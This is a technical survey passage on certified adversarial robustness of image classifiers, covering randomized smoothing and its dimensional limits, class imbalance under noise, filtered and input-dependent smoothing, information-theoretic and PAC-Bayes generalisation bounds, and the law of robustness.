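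Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing*, propose a practical method that uses one additional noise distribution. They prove that it can certify an ℓ2 radius proportional to √d, under what they call mild assumptions. A radius of that size would fully offset the factor of √d lost in converting from ℓ2 to ℓ∞. Some restriction on the base classifier is unavoidable, because a flat boundary with p_A = 0.9 lies 1.28σ from the input whatever the dimension, so no valid certificate could give a radius that grows with d. The benefit for a real network depends on how much its boundary differs from a flat one.

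### What the ℓ2 limit means

Researchers also describe a curse of dimensionality for ℓ2 attacks, which is easy to misread. Wu, Bojchevski and colleagues (2021), in *Completing the Picture*, consider continuous noise distributions in which z and −z are equally likely. They prove that the certified ℓ2 radius is less than

(5/√d) × (the length that a share p_A/(1 − 5 × 10⁻⁷) of the noise stays within)

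The tiny correction to p_A allows for estimation error. Wu and colleagues summarise the result as a radius that scales as 1/√d, but this holds only if the length of the noise stays fixed. Gaussian noise is typically about σ√d long, so the √d cancels and the limit is about 5σ in any high dimension. For σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, the limit is about 2.5 and the actual certified radius is 0.64 on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

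The decline appears if we choose σ = 1/√d, which keeps the noise's length at about 1. The limit is then about 0.09 for CIFAR-10 and 0.013 for ImageNet. With a fixed σ, the certified radius stays the same while the image's length grows as √d, so the radius shrinks relative to the image. For pixel values of about 0.5, an ℓ2 radius of 1 is 3.6% of the length of a CIFAR-10 image and 0.5% of that of an ImageNet image.

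Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing*, split each image into two smaller ones by taking alternating pixels. (Sun and colleagues' method has the same name but works differently.) A separate base classifier votes on noisy copies of each half, and the system adds the two sets of vote shares. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of the leading class in the two halves, the certified radius is

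(σ/√2)(Φ⁻¹(p₁) + Φ⁻¹(p₂))

To change the prediction, an attacker must perturb the two halves by lengths that add up to at least σ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) + Φ⁻¹(p₂)). The halves share no pixels, so the whole perturbation is shortest when both parts are equally long, which gives the factor of 1/√2.

If σ = 0.5 and each half of the image gives the leading class 90% of the vote, the radius is 0.91, compared with 0.64 when the full image gives it 90%. This advantage disappears if both halves' vote shares drop to 82%, so the method relies on each half retaining most of the information needed to classify the image. Xia and colleagues report better accuracy and larger radii on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, so this assumption seems reasonable for photographs. But splitting the image increases the radius by at most a factor of √2 when the halves' vote shares match the full image's, so it doesn't change how the radius scales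 with dimension.

### Decision regions that shrink

Raising σ increases the largest radius that smoothing can certify, but the smoothed classifier may stop predicting some classes. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues, 2021) explains this geometrically. Suppose that one class occupies a ball of radius 1 and another occupies the rest of the space. Even at the centre of the ball, the first class loses its majority when more than half of the noise vectors are longer than 1. This happens at σ = 0.651 in three dimensions, 0.141 in fifty and about 0.018 in 3,072.

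All images with pixel values between 0 and 1 fit inside a ball of radius √d/2. Mohapatra and colleagues' theorem implies that a class whose region lies entirely within this ball has no certifiable points once σ exceeds about 0.707, whatever the dimension. The direct calculation for high dimensions lowers this threshold to about 0.5. However, Cohen and colleagues' classifier with σ = 1.0 was right on 47% of CIFAR-10 images. At that noise level, almost every noisy copy of an image falls outside the ball, so the base network must have learned decision regions that extend well beyond it.

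Smoothing can also shrink unbounded regions. If a class occupies a cone with a 45° angle between its axis and its side, the cross-section at distance h from the tip has radius h. With σ = 0.1 on CIFAR-10, the part of the noise perpendicular to the axis typically has length about 5.5, so smoothing moves the tip back by about that distance. For two classes, every cone narrower than a half-space shrinks. With ten classes and CIFAR-10's dimension, sufficiently large noise shrinks any region that fits inside a cone where the angle between axis and side is below 83.2°.

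Narrow regions also get poorer certificates. Mohapatra and colleagues studied cone-shaped regions in 25 dimensions and calculated the certified radius of a point on the cone's axis as a share of its distance to the original boundary. With the best σ for each cone, the share fell from 0.84 for an 80° cone to 0.49 for a 10° cone.

Training the base network on noisy images offsets some of the shrinkage but can create another bias. In a simplified version of Mohapatra and colleagues' example, class 1 is half of the data and lies entirely at 0. Class 2 is the other half, with 40% of all the data at −0.01 and 10% at 0.99. With σ = 0.5, noise makes the points at 0 and −0.01 practically indistinguishable, so the best classifier for noisy inputs assigns both to class 1, which is more common there. Smoothing keeps those predictions, so the smoothed classifier gets all of class 1 right but only a fifth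 of class 2.

Mohapatra and colleagues found a similar imbalance on CIFAR-10. The table shows their results for networks trained and smoothed with the same σ. In the last column, misclassified images count as having a radius of zero.

| σ | Accuracy on worst class (%) | Accuracy on best class (%) | Mean radius, correctly classified images | Mean radius, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 67.8 | 93.4 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
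| 0.25 | 55.4 | 89.2 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| 0.50 | 42.4 | 81.9 | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| 1.00 | 20.8 | 72.8 | 1.07 | 0.50 |
| 2.00 | 5.4 | 53.2 | 1.40 | 0.38 |
| 3.00 | 1.2 | 41.0 | 1.80 | 0.32 |

The mean radius of correctly classified images keeps rising with σ, but the mean over all images stops rising somewhere around σ = 0.5 to 1.0 because more images are misclassified. Networks trained without noise did much worse. At σ = 0.5, at least eight of the ten classes had zero accuracy, while the best class reached 98%.

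Using more noisy copies of each training image helped only slightly. At σ = 1.0, ten copies raised accuracy on the worst class from 22% to 28%, but fifty copies lowered it to 3%.

### Letting the noise vary

The usual certificate assumes that the noise level σ is the same before and after an attack. This assumption can fail if smoothing uses less noise near a decision boundary and more elsewhere, a natural choice because large noise harms some images more than others. If σ changes, the worst-case base classifier no longer has a flat boundary. Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2022) show that it assigns the rival class to a ball if the attacked input uses less noise than the original, and to everything outside a ball if it uses more.

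In high dimensions, a small change in σ can change the prediction, because the length of the noise hardly varies from one sample to the next. On CIFAR-10, noise with σ = 0.5 has a length of about 27.7, give or take 0.35. With σ = 0.475, the length is about 26.3. Suppose a base classifier returns B for points within 27.0 of the input x and A otherwise. With σ = 0.5, A gets about 98% of the vote at x. If an almost identical input uses σ = 0.475, B gets about 98% there, even though the usual formula would have certified a radius of about 1.0 around x.

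Súkeník and colleagues calculate how far σ can fall before no distance can be certified. With 99.9% of the vote for A, the lower σ must be at least 90.8% of the original on MNIST, 95.3% on CIFAR-10 and 99.4% on ImageNet. The permitted relative change shrinks roughly as 1/√d, and the two values must be even closer to certify a useful distance. Súkeník and colleagues conclude that several earlier methods, which optimised σ separately for each test image, produced invalid certificates.

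Their correction limits how quickly σ can change. For some constant r, they require

|log σ(x) − log σ(x′)| ≤ r‖x − x′‖₂

At a distance a from x, σ must then lie between σ(x)e^(−ra) and σ(x)e^(ra). They prove that checking these two extremes is enough, one with the worst-case ball and the other with its complement. The certified radius is the largest distance at which the rival stays below half the vote in both cases.

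In their experiments, images farther from their 20 nearest training images got more noise. With r = 0.01, an extra distance of 10 raises σ by only about 10%. The method certified more images than constant noise at σ = 0.12 and 0.25, mostly because the maximum certifiable radius was no longer the same for every image. It generally did worse at σ = 0.5. Differences in clean accuracy were not statistically significant, and the imbalance between classes barely changed. Numerical problems prevented them from using the method on ImageNet. Sun and colleagues' two-stage method doesn't need to limit how quickly σ varies, because it certifies that σ stays constant near the input.

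### Discarding unsuitable copies

Adding noise also creates images that no camera would produce. A system could discard noisy copies that look implausible, or that the base classifier is unsure about, and count only the remaining votes. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) shows that putting the filtered vote shares into the usual formula can give an invalid certificate. The share of copies that pass the filter can change as the input moves, and the formula does not account for this.

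In one example, the input is a single number, the noise has standard deviation σ = 1, and the filter keeps only noisy copies below −1 or above 1. The base classifier assigns class 0 to copies below −1 and class 1 to copies above 1. At an input of −0.1, class 0 gets 57.6% of the remaining votes, so the usual formula gives a radius of 0.19, but the prediction changes at 0, which is only 0.1 away.

For any fixed filter, Khilji and colleagues obtain a valid certificate by counting votes as a share of all copies, including the discarded ones. In the example, the shares are 18.4% and 13.6%, and the radius is exactly 0.1. This correction reduces the radius more when the filter is strict. If the filter discards nine copies in ten and A gets 90% of the remaining votes in a two-class problem, A has only 9% of all copies and B has 1%. The radius is then 0.49σ, while counting only the remaining copies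 would give an invalid radius of 1.28σ.

Filtered vote shares are safe to use in the ordinary formula if the set of images the filter accepts is convex, meaning it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. The set of images with pixel values between 0 and 1 is convex, for example. For this filter, the certificate based on all copies would be useless, because practically no noisy CIFAR-10 image at σ = 0.5 has every pixel in range. A system could instead draw each pixel's noise so that the pixel stays in range, and use the resulting vote shares. The set of realistic photographs is not convex, because an average of two photographs usually looks like a double exposure.

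For some other sets, Khilji and colleagues bound how widely the accepted noise can spread in any direction, and derive a certificate from that bound. In a two-dimensional example where the filter accepts two narrow bands, the true distance to the boundary is 0.1. Counting all copies certifies 0.041, the bound on spread certifies 0.095, and the invalid formula gives 0.119. This approach requires a proven bound throughout the neighbourhood of the input, which is hard to obtain for an arbitrary learned filter. They proved one for a simple learned filter on CIFAR-10.2, a newer test set for CIFAR-10's classes, and the resulting certificate covered more images than counting all copies did. For a different filter, released by other researchers, they found label changes inside the radii given by the invalid formula.

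All of these certificates assume that the filter stays the same when the input changes. Even with a convex set, the radius formula is the same as for ordinary Gaussian smoothing, so filtering can enlarge the certified radius only by giving the correct class a larger lead. Converting to ℓ∞ still divides that radius by √d.

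## What do information-theoretic bounds add?

Lipschitz constants limit how far a model's output can move, and norm bounds limit which functions training can produce. Information-theoretic bounds instead limit how much one random quantity reveals about another. What such a bound says about robustness depends on which two quantities it compares:

- The output of a noisy classifier may reveal whether an attacker has changed the input. A limit on this bounds the adversarial robustness gap.
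- The trained weights reveal something about the training set. A limit on this bounds the robust generalisation gap.
- An internal representation reveals something about the input, and an attack can reduce how much. What remains puts a ceiling on the accuracy of any classifier that uses the representation.

### Clean and attacked outputs

When a classifier returns a single noisy prediction, its noisy risk is its average probability of a wrong answer. *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples* (Pinot, Meunier and colleagues, 2021) bounds how far an attacker who can't see the noise in advance can raise this risk.

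The simplest bound uses total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. A wrong answer is one such event, so if no attack can move the output distribution by more than T in total variation, no attack can raise the probability of an error on any image by more than T. Therefore A(f) − R(f) ≤ T.

We don't need to know the network's output distribution to find T. By the data-processing inequality, applying the same function to two random quantities cannot make them easier to tell apart. It's therefore enough to compare the noisy inputs, which are two Gaussian clouds with centres at most ε apart. This gives

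T = 2Φ(ε/(2σ)) − 1

For σ = 0.5 and an ℓ2 budget of ε = 0.25, T is 0.197, so a noisy risk of 10% can rise to at most 29.7%. The Lipschitz argument for smoothing gave almost the same limit on the rise, 0.2.

Total variation adds the same amount whatever the noisy risk is, which is wasteful for an accurate classifier. The Rényi divergence avoids this by working with ratios of probabilities. For an order β above 1, it is

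D = (1/(β − 1)) log E[ratioᵝ]

where the ratio is the density of an outcome under attack divided by its density without one, and the average is over clean outcomes. As β approaches 1, D becomes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio under attack. Higher orders give more weight to the outcomes that the attack makes much more likely. For Gaussian noise, D = βε²/(2σ²). (The theorem in the paper prints σ instead of σ², but its proof has σ².)

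The probability of an error under attack is the clean average of the ratio, counting only the wrong answers. Hölder's inequality bounds this average by a power of the clean error probability, and averaging over images gives

A(f) ≤ (eᴰ R(f))^((β−1)/β)

In the example, an order of 2 gives a bound of 35.8%, and an order of 10 gives 38.8%. The best order, about 4.3, gives 25.8%.

The Neyman–Pearson argument behind the smoothing certificate gives the exact worst case, Φ(Φ⁻¹(R) + ε/σ), which is 21.7%. The table compares the three bounds on adversarial risk for σ = 0.5.

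| Noisy risk (%) | Budget ε | Total variation (%) | Best Rényi order (%) | Neyman–Pearson (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 20.7 | 4.0 | 3.4 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 39.3 | 12.6 | 9.2 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 29.7 | 25.8 | 21.7 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 48.3 | 51.9 | 38.9 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 78.3 | 98.9 | 76.4 |

The Rényi bound is close to exact for an accurate classifier under a weak attack, but it is looser than the total variation bound when errors are common and the attack is strong. For plain Gaussian noise, there is little reason to use either bound, because the exact answer is just as easy to compute.

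Pinot and colleagues also give a bound that depends on the entropy H of the noisy output, a measure of how uncertain the prediction is. With D₁ = ε²/(2σ²), the adversarial robustness gap is at most

1 − e^(−D₁) E[e^(−H)]

In the example, if every image gets a 90-to-10 vote, this bound is 36 percentage points, compared with 20 for total variation. The proof counts any disagreement between a clean prediction and an attacked one as damage, but two noisy predictions often disagree even without an attack, so the bound is still 28 points when ε = 0. It is tighter than the total variation bound only when votes split about 98 to 2 or more unevenly.

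Pinot and colleagues trained a wide residual network on noisy CIFAR-10 images and tested it with one noisy copy of each image. They report clean accuracy above 82% and guaranteed accuracy of 45% against ℓ2 attacks of length 0.5. Their definitions let pixel values run from −1 to 1. If the experiments use that scale, an attack of length 0.5 corresponds to 0.25 on the usual scale from 0 to 1. Cohen and colleagues certified 61% of images at 0.25, with clean accuracy of 77%. Their majority voting explains part of the difference. Another part probably comes from the total variation bound, which deducts the same amount for every image, even when the noisy predictions are unanimous.

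A bound on the adversarial robustness gap says nothing about how large the noisy risk is on new data. Pinot and colleagues tried to fill this gap with a Rademacher bound for all classifiers whose outputs move by at most T:

Rad ≤ √(NK/n) + T

Here K is the number of classes and N is the number of balls of radius ε needed to cover the training images. If 100 balls covered all of CIFAR-10, the first term would be 0.14. But if no ball of that radius holds two training images, N equals n and the term is √10 ≈ 3.2, which makes the bound vacuous. Pinot and colleagues acknowledge that N can grow exponentially with the dimension. The second term doesn't shrink with more data, and the generalisation bound doubles it, so T = 0.197 always contributes 0.39. This agrees with the earlier example in which a smoothed classifier fitted random labels.

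### From privacy to f-divergences

These bounds grew out of research on privacy. An algorithm is differentially private if changing one person's record in a database can raise the probability of any outcome from p to at most eᵃp + b, for small constants a and b. Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretical evidence for adversarial robustness through randomization*, credit Lecuyer and colleagues with applying this definition to adversarial examples, with the image in place of the database and the attack in place of the changed record.

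Gaussian noise satisfies the privacy condition for many pairs of a and b at once, and each pair limits how far the probability of an error can rise. In the example with σ = 0.5 and ε = 0.25, one pair gives a limit of p + 0.197, which is the total variation bound. Another gives 1.675p + 0.050, which equals the exact answer, 21.7%, when p = 10%. Each limit is a straight line in p, and the lowest line at each value of p traces out the Neyman–Pearson curve. A certificate that uses only one pair is therefore weaker than it needs to be for most images.

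Pinot and colleagues chose the Rényi divergence in 2019 because it is easy to compute for a broad family of noise distributions and limiting it also limits total variation. Their theorem also allows noise to be added at a hidden layer. The guarantee then depends on how far the attack can move the activations at that layer. If the earlier layers can stretch a perturbation of 0.25 to 0.75, the noise must be three times as large to give the same guarantee, so the bound again depends on a Lipschitz constant.

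Total variation and the KL divergence are both f-divergences, which average f(ratio) over clean outcomes for a convex function f with f(1) = 0. The hockey-stick divergence, which uses f(t) = max(t − eᵃ, 0), gives the smallest b that satisfies the privacy condition for a given a. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, build on a method by Dvijotham and colleagues that turns any limit on an f-divergence into a certificate. The method finds the smallest lead the leading class could have under attack, given the vote shares that the limit allows. If that lead is positive, the prediction is safe.

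The same calculation bounds error probabilities. In the running example, a limit on the KL divergence allows the error to rise from 10% to as much as 27.8%. With the best Rényi order, solving the problem exactly gives a bound of 25.1%, slightly tighter than the 25.8% from Hölder's inequality. Limits on all the hockey-stick divergences together give the exact value, 21.7%.

The general method therefore offers no numerical gain for Gaussian noise and a test-time attack. It is useful when the density ratio is too complicated for a Neyman–Pearson argument. Rose and Oprea study attackers who alter the training data, sometimes along with the test input. Their defence trains on random subsamples of the data and adds noise to each example, so the number of possible noisy training sets is very large. Rényi divergences add over independent sources of noise. If an attacker moves 100 training images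 by 0.25 each and σ = 0.5, the total divergence is 100 times the divergence for one image.

### What the weights reveal about the training set

The mutual information I(W; S) between the trained weights W and the training set S is zero if the weights have the same distribution whatever the data, and grows as the weights depend on more details of the particular examples. It is measured in nats, each about 1.44 bits.

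Aolin Xu and Maxim Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, proved that for a loss between 0 and 1

|E[R(f) − Rₙ(f)]| ≤ √(I(W; S)/(2n))

where the average is over training sets and any randomness in training. To see why, suppose that the weights did not depend on the n examples. The average loss on those examples would then be an unbiased estimate of the risk, with a random error of order 1/√n. Training introduces a bias, because it picks weights that suit these examples. Mutual information is the KL divergence between the true joint distribution of W and S and the distribution they would have if they were independent, so it limits how large the bias can be.

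The proof needs the loss to be a fixed function of the weights and one example, with values between 0 and 1. An adversarial loss that counts errors meets both conditions. The attacker's search for the worst perturbation is part of computing this loss, so the same inequality holds with A(f) and Aₙ(f). Unlike with norm-based bounds, the attack doesn't complicate the proof. It can still make the bound larger if adversarial training causes the weights to store more information about the training set.

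With n = 50,000, the bound guarantees an expected gap of at most 0.1 only if I(W; S) is at most 1,000 nats, or 0.02 nats per image. For comparison, 50,000 random labels from ten classes contain about 115,000 nats. The bound for a network that memorises them all is above 1, as expected, because a network can't generalise from random labels.

The inequality also gives a lower bound on the information in the weights. If the robust generalisation gap of about 0.50 that Yang and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 is typical of their adversarial training, the weights must contain at least 25,000 nats about the training images and labels. But a network can store a lot of information about the data without generalising badly. For instance, it might record the training images in weights that have no effect on its predictions.

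Nobody knows how to estimate I(W; S) for a large network. It depends on how millions of weights vary from one training set to another, and a training run provides only one sample. The storage size of the weights gives an upper limit, but ten million 32-bit weights can hold 222 million nats, which makes the bound 47. If training is deterministic and the data are continuous, the mutual information can be infinite. Common neural estimators produce lower bounds on mutual information, but a guarantee needs an upper bound.

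### Bounding the information through privacy

He, Fu and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness, Privacy, and Generalization of Adversarial Training*, avoid this estimate by treating training itself as a differentially private algorithm. If changing one training example hardly changes the distribution of the trained weights, the weights can't depend much on that example. For a loss between 0 and 1, their bound on the expected generalisation gap is

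1 − e^(−a) + b·e^(−a)

where a and b are the privacy constants of the whole training run. With b close to zero, a gap of at most 0.1 requires a to be at most 0.105.

To find a, He and colleagues assume that the random choice of training examples at each step adds Laplace noise of scale c to the gradient. Each step then has a privacy constant of 2L/(nc), where L is the largest gradient norm that any example can produce. They combine the steps with a composition theorem. Adversarial training usually produces larger gradients than ordinary training, and He and colleagues call the ratio of adversarial to ordinary gradient size the robustified intensity. In their theory, adversarial training multiplies the privacy constant of ordinary training by this ratio. They conclude that increasing robustness worsens both privacy and generalisation.

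This bound is likely to give poor values. If training takes 80,000 steps on 50,000 images and b is 2 × 10⁻⁷, a stays below 0.105 only if the largest gradient norm is at most about 1.7 times the noise scale. A large network seems unlikely to meet this condition, because the gradient norm combines millions of coordinates while the noise scale describes only one. He and colleagues report that gradient norms are very small compared with the number of weights, but the bound depends on how they compare with the noise.

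Their stated rate of √(log n)/n for the expected gap also assumes a fixed number of training steps. If the number of passes over the data is fixed instead, the number of steps grows with n and the rate becomes √(log n/n), which is similar to that of other bounds.

The assumption about noise is another weakness. He et al. support it with histograms of ten million gradient errors, which resemble a Laplace distribution. But differential privacy has to hold for every possible outcome, including very rare ones, and a histogram can't establish that. The only randomness in ordinary stochastic gradient descent comes from choosing among a finite number of batches, so replacing one example can produce a gradient that was previously impossible.

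In experiments with wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, higher robustified intensity was associated with a larger generalisation gap and more successful membership inference attacks, which try to tell whether an image was in the training set. Both results agree with the theory. However, robustified intensity also rose with the attack budget used in training, so the experiments don't show that larger gradients caused these effects. An upper bound that grows with gradient size doesn't show causation either.

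### PAC-Bayes bounds with useful values

PAC-Bayes bounds replace the mutual information I(W; S) with a quantity we can compute from one training set, the KL divergence of the trained weights' distribution Q from a fixed distribution Q₀. The average of this divergence over training sets is at least I(W; S), with equality only if Q₀ is the average distribution of trained weights. A poor choice of Q₀ can therefore make the bound too large to be useful even when the weights contain little information about the data.

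The spectrally normalised PAC-Bayes bounds are so large partly because they turn a guarantee for random weights into one for a single network. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Risk in Stochastic Neural Networks* (Mustafa, Liznerski and colleagues, 2024) avoids that step by using a classifier that draws new weights from Q for every prediction. PAC-Bayes also requires an upper bound on the adversarial training loss, which a search for attacks can't provide. Mustafa and colleagues obtain one by smoothing each sampled network over noisy inputs and counting an image as an error if the smoothed network misclassifies it or its prediction can't be certified at the required radius.

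The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a network on part of the data, and use its weights as the centre of Q₀. Mustafa and colleagues used 50% of the data for MNIST and 70% for CIFAR-10.
2. Train Q on the remaining data, using attacks on the smoothed classifier and a penalty on the divergence from Q₀.
3. Draw 300 networks from Q and run the smoothing certificate on each remaining training image, with 10,000 noisy copies per certificate.
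4. Combine the share of errors with the KL divergence and corrections for sampling.

Because Q₀ may not depend on the images used in the final bound, only 15,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images count towards n. For certified training error q, the bound is the largest risk p that satisfies

kl(q, p) ≤ (KL(Q‖Q₀) + log(2√n/δ))/n

where kl(q, p) is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities q and p. Suppose that q is 40% and δ = 0.01. If the divergence between Q and Q₀ is 150 nats, the adversarial risk is at most 47%, before the sampling corrections. If it is 1,500 nats, the limit is 62%.

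Mustafa and colleagues obtained bounds on certified error below 100% for a network with 4.8 million weights on MNIST and one with 41 million on CIFAR-10. The certificates cover ℓ2 attacks at σ = 0.5. The paper reports that the bounds were only slightly above the certified error on test images, and that the gap was about the same for both networks. These bounds are far tighter than bounds in the billions, but "below 100%" is a weak standard with ten classes, because always predicting the same class gives an error of about 90%.

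Several experiments show which parts of the method matter. Without the penalty on the divergence, training error improved but the bound became vacuous. On CIFAR-10, the classifier did no better than guessing when Q₀ was chosen without any data. Adversarial training lowered the certified training error without noticeably widening the gap between that error and the bound. Smoothing a network trained without noise gave poor certificates, as expected. With σ = 0.25, the bounds collapsed at radii of 0.7 and above. Sampling explains part of this, since 10,000 noisy copies are too few to certify a radius above about 3.2σ, or 0.8.

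Mustafa and colleagues argue that smoothing is essential because random weights make a classifier more vulnerable, which they prove for linear classifiers. For example, if the weights have ℓ2 norm 3 in 784 dimensions, adding noise of standard deviation 0.1 to each raises the typical norm to 4.1, and an ℓ2 attack does 37% more damage. Smoothing the inputs wouldn't help here, because it doesn't change a two-class linear classifier's decisions. Experiments on CIFAR-10 provide better evidence for smoothing. Smoothed networks consistently had lower certified error than unsmoothed networks had under PGD, even though a certificate overstates the true error and PGD understates it.

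The procedure samples only 300 networks from Q, so it must correct for an unlucky sample, and the size of this correction affects how tight the published bounds are. The theorem in the main text divides the correction by the number of images, while the version in the appendix divides it by the number of sampled networks. The appendix version is right, because the procedure randomly samples networks. For a certified training error of 40%, the main-text version adds about 1 percentage point and the appendix version about 9.

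A simpler alternative to the certificate is to hold 15,000 images out of training and certify a single network on them, which bounds its certified risk to within about 1.1 percentage points at the same 97% confidence. This works for any network and needs no divergence term. PAC-Bayes can use those images for training as well, which matters most when data are scarce. However, training and certifying on CIFAR-10 took about 30 hours on eight A100 graphics cards, and its guarantee covers the randomised, smoothed classifier but not an ordinary network with the average weights.

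### Following the weights during training

A bound for the final weights doesn't explain why robust overfitting sets in during training. Xu and Zhang (2026), in *How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?*, derive PAC-Bayes bounds that change with time. They model adversarial training with momentum as a dynamical system and give formulas for the mean and covariance of the weights at each step. These statistics depend on the learning rate, the curvature of the loss and the randomness of the gradients, and determine the divergence term in the bound.

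A model with one weight shows how the learning rate can matter. Near a minimum, random gradients keep the weight fluctuating, with a variance roughly proportional to the learning rate and inversely proportional to the curvature. A tenfold cut in the learning rate therefore reduces the variance about tenfold. If Q₀ has the variance from before the cut, this adds 0.70 nats to the divergence. For 1,000 such weights and 50,000 images, this could raise the bound on the gap from nearly zero to about 0.08. The smaller fluctuations also tend to lower the training loss, so the bound on adversarial risk itself may rise or fall.

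Xu and Zhang estimate the main quantities in their bound and use them to explain robust overfitting. They also apply the framework to adversarial weight perturbation, which perturbs the weights as well as the inputs during training. According to their analysis, the method narrows the robust generalisation gap by suppressing the directions in which the loss curves most sharply, but too strong a penalty can hinder optimisation. They use PAC-Bayes to explain a change over time, whereas Mustafa and colleagues use it to certify a risk. A bound that rises when overfitting begins would support Xu and Zhang's explanation, but establishing the cause would require changing the curvature or the gradient noise separately and checking whether overfitting changes as predicted.

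### What a representation keeps under attack

A network usually computes an internal representation, such as the activations of a late layer, and then classifies it. Sicheng Zhu, Xiao Zhang and David Evans (2020), in *Learning Adversarially Robust Representations via Worst-Case Mutual Information Maximization*, asked how much accuracy any classifier could achieve with a given representation under attack. Let I_adv be the smallest mutual information between the input and its representation that an attacker can leave by moving each input a distance of at most ε. For K equally common classes,

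adversarial accuracy ≤ (I_adv + log 2)/log K

The bound follows from two standard facts. The representation can't contain more information about the label than about the attacked input, and by Fano's inequality, a classifier with little information about the label must make a certain number of mistakes. Unlike the other bounds, this one limits how good a classifier can be, so it can rule out robustness but never guarantee it.

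Zhu and colleagues calculated a ceiling on adversarial accuracy of about 75% in a case where the measured accuracy was about 50%. With ten equally common classes, that ceiling corresponds to about 1.03 nats of remaining information, compared with the 2.30 nats needed to specify the class. The 25-point gap doesn't mean that a better final layer could reach 75%, because part of the gap may come from the formula. The formula allows 30% accuracy even when no information remains, although guessing would achieve only 10%. The exact form of Fano's inequality lowers the ceiling to about 70%.

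The ceiling also counts information unrelated to the label. Suppose a representation reliably records which of ten equally common backgrounds an image has, but encodes the object in a single number that a small attack can change at will. The attacker can't remove the 2.30 nats of information about the background, so the formula gives no ceiling below 100%, even though adversarial accuracy could be zero. Using the raw image as the representation is an extreme case, because it keeps everything about the attacked input and makes the bound useless.

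Estimates of I_adv can err in both directions. A search for the most damaging attack can miss it, which makes the remaining information look too large. Neural estimators of mutual information usually give lower bounds, which make the remaining information look too small. A classifier could therefore in principle exceed a ceiling calculated from these estimates.

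## Does robustness call for a simpler model or a larger one?

Theoretical results seem to support both simpler and larger models, but most of this conflict disappears once we distinguish a model's number of parameters from the norm or Lipschitz constant of the function it computes. The norm bounds improve as a network's weights shrink, and some of them worsen as the number of weights grows, which seems to favor small models. Other theorems imply that only a very large model can fit noisy data without becoming sensitive to small changes in the input.

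### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, study regression with labels between −1 and 1 and squared-error loss. The model has p parameters, and the d-dimensional inputs have a typical length of about 1. Their theorem has three main assumptions:

- A small change in the parameters changes the function only slightly, and the parameters are not astronomically large.
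- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry. This means that any function with Lipschitz constant L stays within a small multiple of L/√d of its average on nearly all inputs. High-dimensional Gaussians and uniform distributions on spheres have this property, and the theorem also covers mixtures of such distributions.
- The labels are noisy, so even the best possible predictor has an expected squared error of v > 0.

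If training reduces the average squared error to v − a, then with high probability

L ≥ (a/√v) · √(nd/p)

up to a constant and logarithmic factors. For MNIST, with 60,000 images of 784 pixels, the square root is 28 when the model has one parameter per image. It falls to 1 only at nd, or 47 million parameters.

To see why, suppose one function has L = 5 on 784-dimensional Gaussian inputs, and 60,000 inputs get random labels of +1 or −1. The function's average is at least 1 away from one of these labels. By isoperimetry, the function reaches that label at a random input with probability at most about 3 in 10 million. Around 30,000 inputs have that label, so the probability that the function fits them all is at most about e^(−450,000). A class therefore needs roughly e^(450,000) different functions to have a good chance of containing one that fits. If each parameter can take ten meaningfully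 different values, that requires about 195,000 parameters. Halving L roughly quadruples the number of parameters required.

The theorem requires noise because without it, a smooth true function might belong to a small class and fit the data perfectly. Suppose that labels are ±1 and 5% of them are flipped at random. The best predictor outputs ±0.9 and has a squared error of v = 0.19. A model with a lower training error must have fitted some of the flips, which are as unpredictable as random labels. The law doesn't apply to a model whose training stops at an error of 0.19. Bubeck and Sellke therefore suggest early stopping as a way around it, and cite experiments by Rice and colleagues as support.

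The rate is close to the best possible. With n(d + 1) parameters, a model can store every training input with its label and place a smooth bump at each one. This fits any labels with a Lipschitz constant that doesn't grow with n or d.

The law's constants are poor, however. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) gives an explicit version, where the lower bound on L for a perfect fit to the flipped labels is √(nd/p) divided by at least 2,700. At 95% confidence, it also requires about 650,000 training examples. With one parameter per example and d = 784, the bound is about 0.01, but any function that gives +1 and −1 to two inputs a typical distance of 1.4 apart has a Lipschitz constant of at least 1.4. We should therefore treat the law as a statement about how L scales.

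Bubeck and Sellke compare their law with real networks in a discussion they call "highly speculative". In the MNIST experiments of Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about 3 million. If every pixel counts as a dimension, the law would require 47 million parameters. Bubeck and Sellke assume that the images vary in only 15 to 150 effective dimensions, which reduces this to between 1 and 10 million. The same reasoning gives 10 to 100 billion parameters for ImageNet. The agreement on MNIST is weak evidence, because the prediction depends on an assumed effective dimension that spans a tenfold range. The experiments also measured test accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks, whereas the theorem concerns training error and sensitivity in ℓ2.

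A function with a large Lipschitz constant need only be steep somewhere. Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit noisy data while its average squared slope is exponentially small, so their law of robustness does not by itself imply a high adversarial risk.

### A version for classifiers

von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, replace the steepest slope with an average. Their class stability, S, is the average ℓ2 distance from an input to the classifier's decision boundary. Rescaling the scores doesn't affect it. Suppose that a class contains a finite number of classifiers, and let p be the logarithm of that number, with p at least n. If a classifier's training error rate is at least a below the best error rate that the class can achieve on fresh data, then under isoperimetry and mild conditions

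S ≤ (constant/a) · √(p/(nd))

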